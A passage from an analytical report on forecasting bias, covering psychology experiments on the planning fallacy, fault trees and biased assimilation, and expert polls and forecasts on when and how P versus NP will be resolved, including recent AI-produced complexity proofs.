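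This fits the idea that people run late because they do not think about obstacles, but does not establish it. Students who finished on time were no more likely to have mentioned past experience than students who finished late. The students also hardly mentioned their deadlines, even though their predictions followed the deadlines closely, so the tapes did not capture everything that influenced them.

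### When somebody else is doing the work

The fourth and fifth studies used a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. The computer recorded when each student finished. Forty-one students who predicted in the ordinary way expected, on average, to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. The researchers then recruited 123 other students as observers, told each one about one of these 41, and asked when that person would finish. The observers' average prediction was 8.5 days, 1.7 days too late.

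Observers who saw only the student's written plans and prediction still answered 8.0 days. Nearly 59% of them mentioned possible problems, compared with 10% of the students who had to do the work. Two people could therefore read the same plan and err in opposite directions, depending on whose job it was. Buehler and colleagues suggest that people doing a task work out how to finish it, while observers judge whether the plan is believable.

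The observers were no more accurate than the students. Their predictions were off by an average of 2.7 days, early or late, compared with 1.8 days for the students, a difference that could be due to chance. The results also don't show that observers are always too pessimistic. The students finished this tutorial earlier than they said they usually finished such work, so an observer who relied on their past record would predict too late a finish. The same observer would be too optimistic about a job that went worse than usual.

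Researchers working on a hard scientific goal may similarly become optimistic by thinking through their plan for the next experiment, while outsiders may become pessimistic by looking for its weak points. The tutorial study makes this plausible, but it compared predictions about only an hour's work.

### Causes missing from the list

A *fault tree* is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and engineers use it to estimate how often a complex system will break down. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published two years earlier, in which students studied a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned them that the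 categories shown probably did not cover everything.

Each student divided 100 failures among the branches. If the students had allowed properly for the missing branches, "all other problems" would have grown by the share those branches received in the full tree.

| Who judged, and which tree | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if it absorbed the missing branches | "Other" as judged |
|---|---|---|---|
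| Students, first shortened tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, second shortened tree | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, first shortened tree | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students gave most of the omitted causes' share to the causes still listed. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. A forecaster who lists the known ways a project could fail may likewise give too little probability to "other" and underestimate the overall chance of failure.

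The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because with the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share into "other", while the students moved 16%. Only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error, though they did not fully correct for it.

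Part of the error may be reasonable. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for it, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. The availability explanation is that the missing causes do not come to mind. The credibility explanation is that people trust the diagram, which gives them some reason to think that whoever drew it included the main causes. That reason is weaker for a list of obstacles to a scientific goal, because even the best-informed author cannot include facts nobody has discovered. However, the causes missing from the shortened trees were ordinary ones that most drivers could have named, so the experiment did not measure how people allow for causes that nobody knows. It still gives little reason to expect people to do better with those.

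If people give missing items too little weight, writing those items out should help. Psychologists call this *unpacking*. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested it in 2004 by having people break a task into its steps before estimating how long it would take. Moher reports in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* that people who did so gave longer estimates and showed less of the planning fallacy. The idea comes from *support theory*, which holds that people judge an event more likely when a description spells out the ways it could happen.

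Later tests were less encouraging. Huang (2021) had online workers unpack a to-do list and found that this did not reduce the planning fallacy. A research poster by Carney (2023) reports that unpacking lengthened estimates only under *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than missing knowledge. Carney had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate. If the poster's finding holds, unpacking may do little to help forecasters whose uncertainty comes mainly from undiscovered facts.

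Spelling out dangers can also make people too pessimistic. Slovic and colleagues describe how biologists raised the remote possibility that newly engineered organisms might escape from laboratories. The public first praised the biologists for their honesty, but as the frightening scenarios spread, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the biologists came under attack. In experiments on causes of death, people judged murder about as common as fatal strokes, although strokes killed about 11 times as many. They gave too much weight to dramatic dangers and too little to undramatic ones. People may therefore pay too much attention to an obstacle that makes a good story and too little to a dull one, such as a chemical that degrades slowly in storage.

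### Errors about "all" and "at least one"

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a gamble on a single simple event and a gamble on a combination of several such events. Their choices showed that they overestimated the chance that all of the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases, their judgments stayed too close to the probability of a single event.

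Suppose a project has eight independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The chance that all eight succeed is 43%, but someone whose estimate stays close to 90% might guess 70%, which is too optimistic. Now suppose there are eight independent routes to the goal, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 57%, but the same person, now staying close to 10%, might guess 30%, which is too pessimistic.

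The same pair of errors applies to surprises.

| What the forecaster judges | Usual error | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| All the required steps will succeed | Too high | Enthusiast |
| At least one of many possible obstacles will appear | Too low | Enthusiast |
| At least one of several routes will work | Too low | Pessimist |
| At least one of many possible simplifications will appear | Too low | Pessimist |

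Of the experimental findings, this comes closest to a single cause for forgetting both obstacles and simplifications. Someone who considers possible obstacles one at a time may find each unlikely and conclude that none will appear, and may dismiss possible simplifications in the same way. Which error matters more depends on whether the goal has more required steps or more alternative routes.

Other experiments support both halves of Bar-Hillel's result. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked for the probability that three separate events would all happen. That probability can't exceed the probability of the least likely event, but fewer than half of the participants consistently respected this limit. Beyth-Marom, in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied the type of event and the way of answering. People used different strategies in different situations,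 but all the strategies led to overestimates.

Carlson and Yates found in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, although it can't be less likely than either. The pattern suggested that people were averaging the two likelihoods. If one route has a 60% chance of success and a backup has 10%, the average is 35%, even though adding the backup can't lower the overall chance below 60%. An enthusiast who mentions a weak second route may therefore make the whole plan sound less likely to succeed.

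Bar-Hillel's finding that people's answers are too high is compatible with the multiple stage fallacy, which makes answers too low, because the two errors come from different procedures. People in these experiments mostly judged the combination by feel and multiplied too little, whereas Silver multiplied chances that were too low. A forecaster who switches from judging by feel to multiplying may start underestimating instead of overestimating.

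### Welcome and unwelcome evidence

Enthusiasts and pessimists often read the same experiments but disagree about which to trust. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) proposed that people with strong opinions accept supporting evidence at face value and examine contrary evidence critically, a tendency they called *biased assimilation*. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the original experiment and their replication of it in an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*.

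Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students and selected 24 who firmly supported capital punishment and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

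The students rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. In 2014, Guess and Coppock replicated this part of the result by giving the same materials to 118 people online, with gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points in the same directions.

The second claim was that mixed evidence drives people further apart, which the 1979 authors called *attitude polarization*. After reading both studies, supporters of capital punishment said they had become more favourable to it, and opponents said they had become less so. The 2014 participants said the same. But both experiments asked people to report how their own views had changed. Other researchers compared opinions measured before and after, and according to Guess and Coppock, no replication of that kind has found polarization.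 Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), for example, found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, but the polarization they observed on capital punishment was in people's reports of their own change.

The original design also had no control group, because every student read both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Two further experiments on other topics also found no sign that unwelcome information strengthens people's original views. Velez and Liu (2025) may have found an exception. In *Confronting core issues*, they used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held position. Some participants became more extreme, but only when the arguments were hostile and insulting.

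Peter Ditto and David Lopez argued in 1992 that people apply a stricter standard to conclusions they dislike. The Stanford experiment can't distinguish this from a stricter standard for surprising conclusions, because Lord and his colleagues chose students whose beliefs about deterrence matched their attitude to the death penalty. The study each student disliked was therefore also the one whose result they didn't expect. The distinction matters for forecasting because it can be rational to distrust a surprising result.

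Suppose a chemist is 90% sure that a new battery design works and 80% sure that a planned test is sound. A sound test always gives the right answer, and a flawed one is equally likely to give either answer. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then gives these figures.

| | Before the test | If the battery passes | If the battery fails |
|---|---|---|---|
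| Chance that the design works | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| Chance that the test was sound | 80% | 88% | 44% |

The chemist rates the same test twice as highly when the battery passes as when it fails. This is not biased, because a bad test is a more likely explanation for a failure when there was good reason to expect success. But the failure must still lower the chemist's confidence, in this case from 90% to 50%.

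Now suppose a rival is only 10% sure that the design works, and both see one test pass and another fail. They will disagree about which test was probably flawed, but the two results cancel, so the chemist returns to 90% and the rival to 10%. They rate the evidence differently without moving further apart, which is roughly what the replications found. Guess and Coppock make the related point that people can learn from a study they rate poorly. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, bases a general theory of political persuasion on Bayesian reasoning and supports it with 20 survey experiments.

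The Bayesian defence works only if the original 90% rests on evidence, so a chemist who reached that figure by hoping cannot use it to discredit a test. The chemist must also count the earlier belief only once. Someone who decides that a test was flawed because its result was surprising, and then ignores the result because the test was flawed, is still 90% sure when the correct answer is 50%. An enthusiast can dismiss one sign of an obstacle after another this way, and a pessimist can do the same with signs of progress.

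### Remedies

Buehler and colleagues tested the outside view in their fourth study by having some students use their own past record. Before making a prediction, one group described how early or late they had finished similar assignments. Another group did this, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

| Group | Predicted | Actual | Finished by the predicted time | Average miss, early or late |
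|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and wrote the story | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past barely reduced optimism by itself. Connecting it to the present task removed the overall optimism, but the average error stayed about the same. The students who wrote the story were no better at predicting which of them would run late. They gave later dates, so some became too pessimistic and offset those who were still too optimistic. The thesis students' worst-case dates were also no more accurate than their best guesses, missing by an average of 23.2 days compared with 22.6.

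Removing the bias still helps someone planning many projects, because the remaining errors tend to cancel in the total. It helps much less with a single forecast.

The forum post *Planning Fallacy* recommends a stronger version of the outside view for projects that resemble earlier ones, in which the planner asks how long similar projects took, ignores whatever seems special about this one, and accepts the answer however long it sounds. This method would have worked badly for the computer tutorial. The students said they usually finished such assignments 1.3 days before the deadline, but they finished this one 2.7 days early when they had a week and 4.9 days early when they had two. Predictions taken straight from their record would have been too late by 1.4 and 3.6 days, a larger bias than the one they showed without help. Records kept at the time would correct wrong memories of past projects,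 but a new project may still differ from the old ones in a way that matters.

Another remedy is to *consider the opposite*, which means imagining how one's expectation could be wrong. Buehler and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which imagining other outcomes reduced overconfidence. A planner can also do this with a *premortem*, which involves supposing that the project has already failed and listing the reasons. The story-writing task resembled a premortem, since the students had to explain how they would finish later than they hoped. The researchers admit that they can't tell whether the students' own history made the difference or whether any pessimistic story would have worked as well.

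In a 2012 study by Buehler and others, described on a Colby College page, people who pictured themselves doing a task as if watching from outside generally thought of more possible setbacks. Discussing a forecast in a group seems to make people more optimistic. According to the British Psychological Society, people who estimated times together focused on their own and their team-mates' skills. The researchers advised collecting separate forecasts and combining them.

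All of these remedies make forecasts more pessimistic, which suits a planner who has forgotten obstacles but would worsen the error of a pessimist who has forgotten simplifications. The technique of considering the opposite could help both, if the pessimist used it to imagine reaching the goal early.

### From student assignments to decades of research

None of these experiments had people list undiscovered simplifications as well as obstacles. Buehler and colleagues sorted thoughts about the future into plans and problems, with no separate category for unexpected help, and the fault trees contained only causes of failure. The thesis students came closest when they gave a best-case date, but they did not have to say what might make the work go so well. Support theory suggests that writing out possible simplifications would make them seem more likely, just as writing out obstacles does. If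 so, a forecast could depend heavily on which list the forecaster wrote first.

There is better evidence that people underestimate surprises in general. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range that should have a 98% chance of containing an unknown number, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. These people were overconfident, but the figures do not show whether the truth was usually better or worse than they expected.

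Experts can make the same mistake. In 1976, seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If each range really had a 50% chance and the misses were independent, all seven would miss less than 1% of the time. But they all judged the same embankment, so one unusual property of the clay could have caused all seven misses.

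The tasks in these studies also differ from long research in ways that more participants would not fix. Nearly every student eventually finished, and none had to consider whether a discovery might make the essay impossible. Students who fell behind could catch up by working harder near the deadline, but extra effort will not help a scientist whose chosen approach cannot work. The students had also finished dozens of assignments before, and they learned within weeks whether their prediction for this one was right. A researcher forecasting a goal thirty years away may make only one or two such forecasts in a career, and may retire before learning whether they were right.

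## What complexity theorists expect about P and NP

Complexity theorists, who study how much work it takes to solve a problem, have been guessing at the answer to P versus NP since the early 1970s, but the problem remains unsolved. Bill Gasarch polled the field on it and published the results in 2002, 2012 and 2019.

### Gasarch's three polls

For the first poll, reported in *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), Gasarch posted questions to theory newsgroups and emailed theorists whose addresses he happened to have. Exactly 100 people answered. For the second, reported in his *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*, he asked more than 200 theorists and put the questions on his blog, and 152 people answered. The third, reported in his *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, used an online form, and 124 people answered. Some respondents to the third poll were not specialists, and of the 94 who gave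 their highest degree, 61 had a doctorate.

| | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 100 | 152 | 124 |
| Expected P≠NP | 61 | 126 | 109 |
| Expected P=NP | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Chose neither | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| P≠NP, as a share of everyone | 61% | 83% | 88% |
| P≠NP, as a share of those who chose a side | 87% | 91% | 88% |

Among respondents who chose a side, the split on P versus NP hardly changed between Gasarch's 2002 and 2019 polls. The share of all respondents who expected P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in the second poll and 88% in 2019, and Gasarch saw a "definite trend" between the first two polls. But most of the rise came from fewer abstentions. In 2002 respondents answered in their own words and 22 gave no opinion, while the 2019 form allowed only yes or no.

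Gasarch's blog post *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019) gives a different figure for P≠NP, "about 80%". His paper gives 109 out of 124, so 88% is correct. The 80% may come from another question in the same poll, which 72 of 89 people answered with P≠NP.

People who already expected P≠NP were asked to imagine hearing from three eminent theorists that somebody had settled P versus NP, without hearing which way, and to guess the answer. A person can be nearly certain of P≠NP and still find this hard, because a clever algorithm could turn up tomorrow, while a proof that no such algorithm exists seems a long way off. Suppose a theorist is 95% sure that P≠NP, and thinks that a proof has a 0.1% chance of appearing this year if P≠NP, while an algorithm has a 2% chance of appearing this year if P=NP. On hearing the news, the theorist's confidence in P≠NP should drop from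 95% to 49%.

Gasarch said he would switch to P=NP and was surprised that only 17 people said they would. Several respondents explained that the three visitors he named all believe P≠NP. Fortnow said he would have answered differently if the visitors had been algorithm designers.

Gasarch also reports that 99% of the people known to have thought seriously about the problem chose P≠NP, compared with 87% of everybody else. He doesn't give the size of the expert group, but its percentages on two other questions fit 13 people. If all 13 chose P≠NP, then 96 of the other 111 did too, which matches his 87%. So the "99%" probably means that about 13 people, whom Gasarch picked by his own judgement, all agreed.

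The 2012 poll has a less subjective comparison. Gasarch looked at the 21 respondents who had won one of several major prizes or belonged to the US national academies of science or engineering. Seventeen of them (81%) expected P≠NP, about the same share as among all respondents, though two of the seventeen expected it only weakly. Two others expected P=NP, and two said they didn't know. The evidence that the best-informed theorists are more certain than the rest is therefore rather weak.

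### When they expected an answer

By Gasarch's count, 62% of respondents in 2002 expected somebody to settle the question before 2100, compared with 53% in 2012 and 66% in 2019. These figures are less reliable than those on the answer itself. In 2002, 21 people named no date, so the 62 who said "before 2100" were 78% of those who named one. The 2012 article gives 63% as the share who expected a later date, but 63 was the number of people, which is 41%, and the later dates it lists account for only 42 of them. The dates listed for 2019 add up to more than the 124 people who took part. The fall and rise could easily be noise, and Gasarch was amazed by the rise because he knew of little or no progress since 2012.

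Some forecasts have already failed. In the first poll, 17 of the 79 people who answered the question about timing expected a solution by the end of 2019. Juris Hartmanis, one of the founders of the field, predicted 2012. The mathematician Jeff Hirst recalled telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that the problem would "for sure" be solved by 1990.

The respondents whose predicted dates have passed may have forgotten obstacles, as enthusiasts tend to do. But while the problem stays open, only early forecasts can be proven wrong. A respondent who predicted 2100 in the first poll may have guessed too late by just as many years, and nobody can tell yet.

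The history of other conjectures gives an outside view of when P versus NP will be resolved. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019) describes how Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette collected 144 mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by 2012. Their best model gave an open conjecture a 1% chance of being solved each year, whatever its age. At that rate, a problem open in 2019 has a 56% chance of being solved by 2100. (This can't be compared directly with the 66% in the poll, because respondents who each believed 56% could all have answered "before 2100".) Hisano and Sornette thought that mathematics had changed too much over time, and that there was too little data, for a meaningful conclusion, and AI has since changed mathematics a good deal more.

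### Williams's 20% for P=NP

A poll of this kind counts how many people choose each answer, but doesn't measure how sure they are. In his 2018 paper *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, the MIT theorist Ryan Williams gave P≠NP a probability of 80%. He said in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, an interview with Peterman, that his first figure was about 75%, and that he raised it after Aaronson, a college classmate, protested.

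In *NP is Hard*, Fortnow (2018) replied that 20% was "nearly 20% too high". He was even more surprised by Williams's 80% chance that two much larger classes, NEXP and coNEXP, are the same. If they are, every tautology with a compact enough description has a short proof, which Fortnow found hard to imagine. Williams thinks shortcuts are more likely for problems with compact descriptions, because such problems have a lot of structure. He gave the exponential-time version of P≠NP, which says that NEXP differs from EXP, only a 45% chance.

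Much of the disagreement between people who give P≠NP an 80% chance and people who are nearly certain of it depends on how likely it is that a fast algorithm would have gone undiscovered for half a century if one existed. Someone might start from even odds and assume that, if P≠NP, there was a 95% chance that nobody would have proved it by now. They would then reach Williams's 80% for P≠NP if they thought there was a 24% chance of missing an existing algorithm, and 99% if they thought that chance was 1%. The lack of a proof barely affects either result, as Aaronson argued, because it was likely whether or not P equals NP.

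Aaronson thinks a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would have been difficult to miss. *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* compares the known problems in NP to a map of the United States. Tens of thousands of problems with fast algorithms cluster on one coast, and the NP-complete problems, which either all have fast algorithms or all lack them, cluster on the other. A single link between the coasts would prove P=NP, but nobody has found one in half a century.

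The large numbers of problems known to be in P and known to be NP-complete slightly exaggerate the evidence that P ≠ NP. The NP-complete problems can all be translated into one another, so if one has no fast algorithm, none of them does, and ten thousand failures to find one amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent tests. But the problems look different and attract different people, so someone working on protein folding might have noticed a shortcut that people scheduling flights had missed.

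Richard Lipton, a theorist who long took P=NP seriously, doubts that people have searched hard enough for a fast algorithm. In *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?* (2014), he points out that attempts to prove P=NP don't get research funding because everyone "knows" they would be a waste of time. If so, the failure to find an algorithm is weaker evidence against P=NP than it looks. But engineers and programmers have wanted fast methods for these problems for decades, whatever theorists believed. Their failure is strong evidence against a simple, practical algorithm, but weaker evidence against a strange one too slow to be useful, since nobody outside theory would have been looking for it.

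### How often algorithms have surprised people

Williams's main reason for his 20% is that algorithms keep surprising him and lower bounds hardly ever do. An algorithm establishes an *upper bound*, the most work a problem can require, while a *lower bound* is a proof that no method can solve the problem with less than a certain amount of work. He says that theorists usually already expected the lower bounds they prove. Emanuele Viola argues from a similar imbalance and goes further. He writes in his author's note in Theory of Computing that after worrying about the question for half his life, he has decided to believe that P=NP.

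Many results have surprised theorists. Lane Hemaspaandra, who edits the column in which the polls appeared, recalled in 2012 that most theorists had once expected NL to differ from coNL. Roughly, they thought that it would be harder for a computer with very little memory to confirm that a maze has no way through than to confirm that it has one. Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved them wrong. Lipton's example from geometry is the Borsuk conjecture, which says that any *d*-dimensional object can be cut into *d* + 1 pieces that are all smaller across than the original. After sixty years, Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai showed that the number needed can grow exponentially with the square root of *d*. Lipton himself had worked on proving that a certain very restricted kind of computer could not take a majority vote, and David Barrington then showed that it could.

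Fortnow called this cherry-picking and objected that the big surprises all came in the first two decades of the problem. Since the early 1990s, he said, theorists had found surprising proofs, but only of results they already expected, such as a fast test for prime numbers. Williams himself supplied a counterexample in 2025. Theorists had known since the 1970s that a computation of *t* steps can be done with slightly less than *t* units of memory, and they commonly thought this was about the best possible. Williams reduced it to roughly the square root of *t*. He spent a long time looking for a mistake, and one colleague he trusted would not read past the abstract.

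That story is good evidence that experts underestimate undiscovered simplifications in their own field, but weaker evidence about P versus NP. Theorists prove far more upper bounds than lower bounds, so they would see more surprising algorithms even if both kinds of result were equally likely to be surprising. Lower bounds can also surprise people. In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved one for matrix multiplication, which refuted something many of Aaronson's colleagues had believed with extreme confidence.

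Another argument for P≠NP is that it explains so much else. A commenter on Fortnow's post said that if P=NP, theorists have no good explanation for why some problems seem so much harder than others, and ought to hear one before changing their minds. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, agrees with Aaronson that in another science P≠NP would already count as a law of nature. This is a fair argument, though its strength may come partly from theorists having spent fifty years building on P≠NP and hardly any time developing an alternative.

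Williams disbelieves the strong exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P≠NP, under which the hardest general problems in NP allow almost no improvement on trying every possibility. All his attempts to refute it have failed, some of them ridiculously, but they gave him methods that solved other problems. He says its truth is now almost irrelevant to him, because believing it false gives him good ideas. Like Nielsen's prejudice in favour of a simple algorithm for intelligence, this belief is useful for choosing what to work on, but its usefulness is no reason to change a forecast.

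### Three barriers to a proof

Theorists have some idea of why a proof of P≠NP is so hard to find. Aaronson (2017) surveys three *barriers*, which are theorems showing that whole families of methods cannot settle the question.

The first is *relativization*. An oracle is an imaginary device that instantly answers one kind of question for any computer attached to it. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them differ. Many standard arguments, such as those in which one machine imitates another step by step, still work when every machine has the same oracle. Such an argument can't settle whether P equals NP, because it would have to reach the same conclusion with both oracles.

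Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the barrier called *natural proofs* in the 1990s. Someone trying to prove that a function needs a large circuit, meaning a large network of simple logical operations, will often look for a property that most random functions have, that no function with a small circuit has, and that a computer can test for fairly quickly. But such a test would also distinguish truly random functions from *pseudorandom* ones, which small circuits produce and which are supposed to look random to any fast test. So if good pseudorandom functions exist, this approach must fail. According to *The P versus NP Problem* (2010), every method tried up to then for general circuits was of this kind, and the best known lower bound on circuit size for an explicitly described function was only about four times the size of the input.

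Aaronson and Avi Wigderson added another barrier, *algebrization*, in 2008. Around 1990, theorists had got past the relativization barrier on some other questions by rewriting logical formulas as polynomials. Aaronson and Wigderson gave the computers oracles that could also be rewritten as polynomials, and showed that the polynomial method was still not enough to settle P versus NP.

In this report's terms, the barriers are obstacles to a proof that P≠NP, and blocking discoveries for particular routes to one. They explain why the proof is missing, but they are not evidence that P=NP. Relativization rules out simple proofs of P=NP as well as simple proofs of P≠NP. The natural proofs barrier relies on an assumption that would be false if P=NP, because a fast algorithm for NP could distinguish every pseudorandom function from a truly random one.

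Some problems that look as if they require a huge search, such as pairing people off according to whom they will accept, have fast algorithms. A proof that P ≠ NP must also avoid implying that these problems are hard. In 2012 Aaronson called this requirement the biggest barrier of all.

Finding an algorithm may not avoid the need to prove lower bounds either. A comment under Fortnow's post reports that Lipton had second thoughts about P=NP when he realised that any proof of it would also have to establish strong lower bounds for circuits, and that none of the proposed strategies seemed to allow for this. Williams has used this connection between algorithms and lower bounds to work towards proofs of impossibility. *Some Ways of Thinking Algorithmically About Impossibility* suggests treating programs as the input to another program that analyses them, so that progress on algorithms leads to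 such proofs.

### What P=NP would make easier

In the 2019 poll, 68 of 118 people thought a proof of P=NP would have a big effect on practical computing, and 50 thought it would not. One respondent imagined human immortality within five years. Another compared such a proof to the discovery of a polynomial-time method for linear programming, a standard planning technique. He thought that discovery had made little practical difference.

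Both could be right, because P=NP covers very different situations. The table shows how many steps the fastest method would take on a problem of size *n* = 1,000, for several possible running times.

| Answer | Running time | Steps when *n* = 1,000 | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P=NP | *n*³ | 10⁹ | Yes |
| P=NP | 10⁴⁰ × *n* | 10⁴³ | No |
| P=NP | *n*¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10³⁰⁰⁰ | No |
| P≠NP | *n* to the power log log *n* | about 9 × 10⁹ | Yes |
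| P≠NP | 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰¹ | No |

The fourth row uses logarithms to base 2. Its exponent keeps growing as *n* grows, so the method does not count as polynomial. But when *n* is 1,000, the exponent is only about 3.3, and an ordinary computer would finish the calculation in seconds. So the undiscovered simplification that engineers want could exist even if P≠NP.

Vladik Kreinovich, a respondent in the first poll, thought P=NP quite possible but expected a factor like the one in the second row. Lipton and his co-blogger Ken Regan call such algorithms *galactic*, meaning that they are fast according to the theory but not worth running on any problem that would fit on Earth. Lipton (2012), in *Why We Lose Sleep Some Nights*, thinks cryptography could survive a galactic algorithm. Much of complexity theory could not survive one, because many of its theorems are interesting only if P≠NP.

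A proof that P=NP might also show that a fast algorithm exists without saying what it is. Donald Knuth, one of the best-known computer scientists to take P=NP seriously, complained in the 2019 poll that people keep confusing the existence of an algorithm with knowing what it is. Mathematicians already know that some questions about networks have fast algorithms that nobody can write down. NP problems are not quite like this, because Leonid Levin described a method that, if P=NP, finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks any solution they produce. But if the fast program is 1,000 bits long, it gets roughly one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the computer's time, so Levin's method is about 10³⁰¹ times slower than that program.

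A usable algorithm would also benefit mathematics. Scientific American explains that computers can check proofs efficiently, which makes the search for a proof an NP problem. A mathematician could choose a statement and a maximum proof length, and either get a proof or learn that none that short exists. The algorithm would not help with a statement whose shortest proof is astronomically long. Stephen Fenner, who said in the first poll that nobody will ever settle P versus NP, suspects that many simple statements have only proofs that long.

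### Two forecasts from late 2026

Aaronson and Fortnow both firmly expect P≠NP, but by the end of 2026 they disagreed about when anyone would prove it. In 2012 Aaronson said he could not tell whether a proof would take decades, centuries or millennia. On 25 November 2026, in the post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off.

He had two main reasons. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved that VP≠VNP, an algebraic version of P≠NP that theorists had treated as a "warmup" since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). He had also never expected the lower bound for matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P≠NP.

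Fortnow responded to the general excitement eight days later on the blog Computational Complexity. He still doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. He argues that proving P≠NP would require showing that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network, and that nobody really understands why neural networks can do what they do. He compares setting language models to work on the problem with getting a crowd of cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

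A reader named Patrick replied that people could once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. A proof had to rule out every denser arrangement, and mathematicians eventually proved the conjecture using techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it. Patrick also thought that AI might soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months, and that Fortnow was therefore in effect confident that people would fail for hundreds of years.

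Patrick's first point seems right. The proofs of VP≠VNP also rule out infinitely many possible methods, so having infinitely many to rule out cannot be what makes P versus NP hopeless. Fortnow's better argument, that no known approach comes close, has some support from people who were impressed by the new results. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that the original problem still needs new mathematical methods (Zhang, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). But needing new methods is a weaker objection than it was a year earlier, because the VP≠VNP proofs went far beyond earlier techniques, according to Tom Gur of Cambridge in the same article.

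Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson gave a probability or a date. If a proof appears in 2045 while Fortnow is alive, he will have been wrong, but Aaronson could reasonably argue either way about whether that was "not far".

### Looking for bias without knowing the answer

The 109 people who chose P≠NP in 2019 will all be right or all be wrong, so a proof would reveal very little about their judgement in general. The gap between experts and others doesn't help either, because the experts may know more, or people who doubt P≠NP may be less likely to spend a career in a field where researchers assume it.

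The polls contain some evidence of simpler errors. If P=NP, then the polynomial hierarchy, a series of larger complexity classes, also collapses into P. In the 2019 poll, ten people who said that P=NP also answered a question about the hierarchy, and two of them said that it does not collapse. Gasarch thought they were confused. Because so few people voted for P=NP, a handful who were confused, or who were being contrarian as a few admitted in the first poll, can make up a noticeable part of the minority.

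How the question was asked mattered too. Another question was whether flipping coins lets a computer solve more problems quickly. In 2012, only 13 people volunteered an opinion, and all said no. In 2019, the form asked everyone, and 33 of the 94 who answered said yes. Gasarch suspected that the form had led people to vote without really knowing.

Hope can't fully explain the consensus that P≠NP. Fortnow would welcome P=NP and calls a world in which it holds beautiful, while Aaronson, in *Two P vs. NP updates (neither of them technical)*, calls that world hideous, yet they are equally sure that P≠NP. Hope may still affect how individuals weigh the evidence.

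The polls also contain too few forecasts to test for bias. Gasarch's 2019 poll asked only eight or nine yes-or-no questions about mathematics, and several are logically connected, so a proof of P=NP would settle most of the others. Even if every question were resolved, the answers would provide only a few independent tests.

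## How open questions about computation were settled

P versus NP is still open, but people and AI systems have settled many related questions on which theorists already had opinions. Their guesses about the answer should be scored separately from their guesses about when it would come, because an expert can do well on the first and very badly on the second.

### Four older cases

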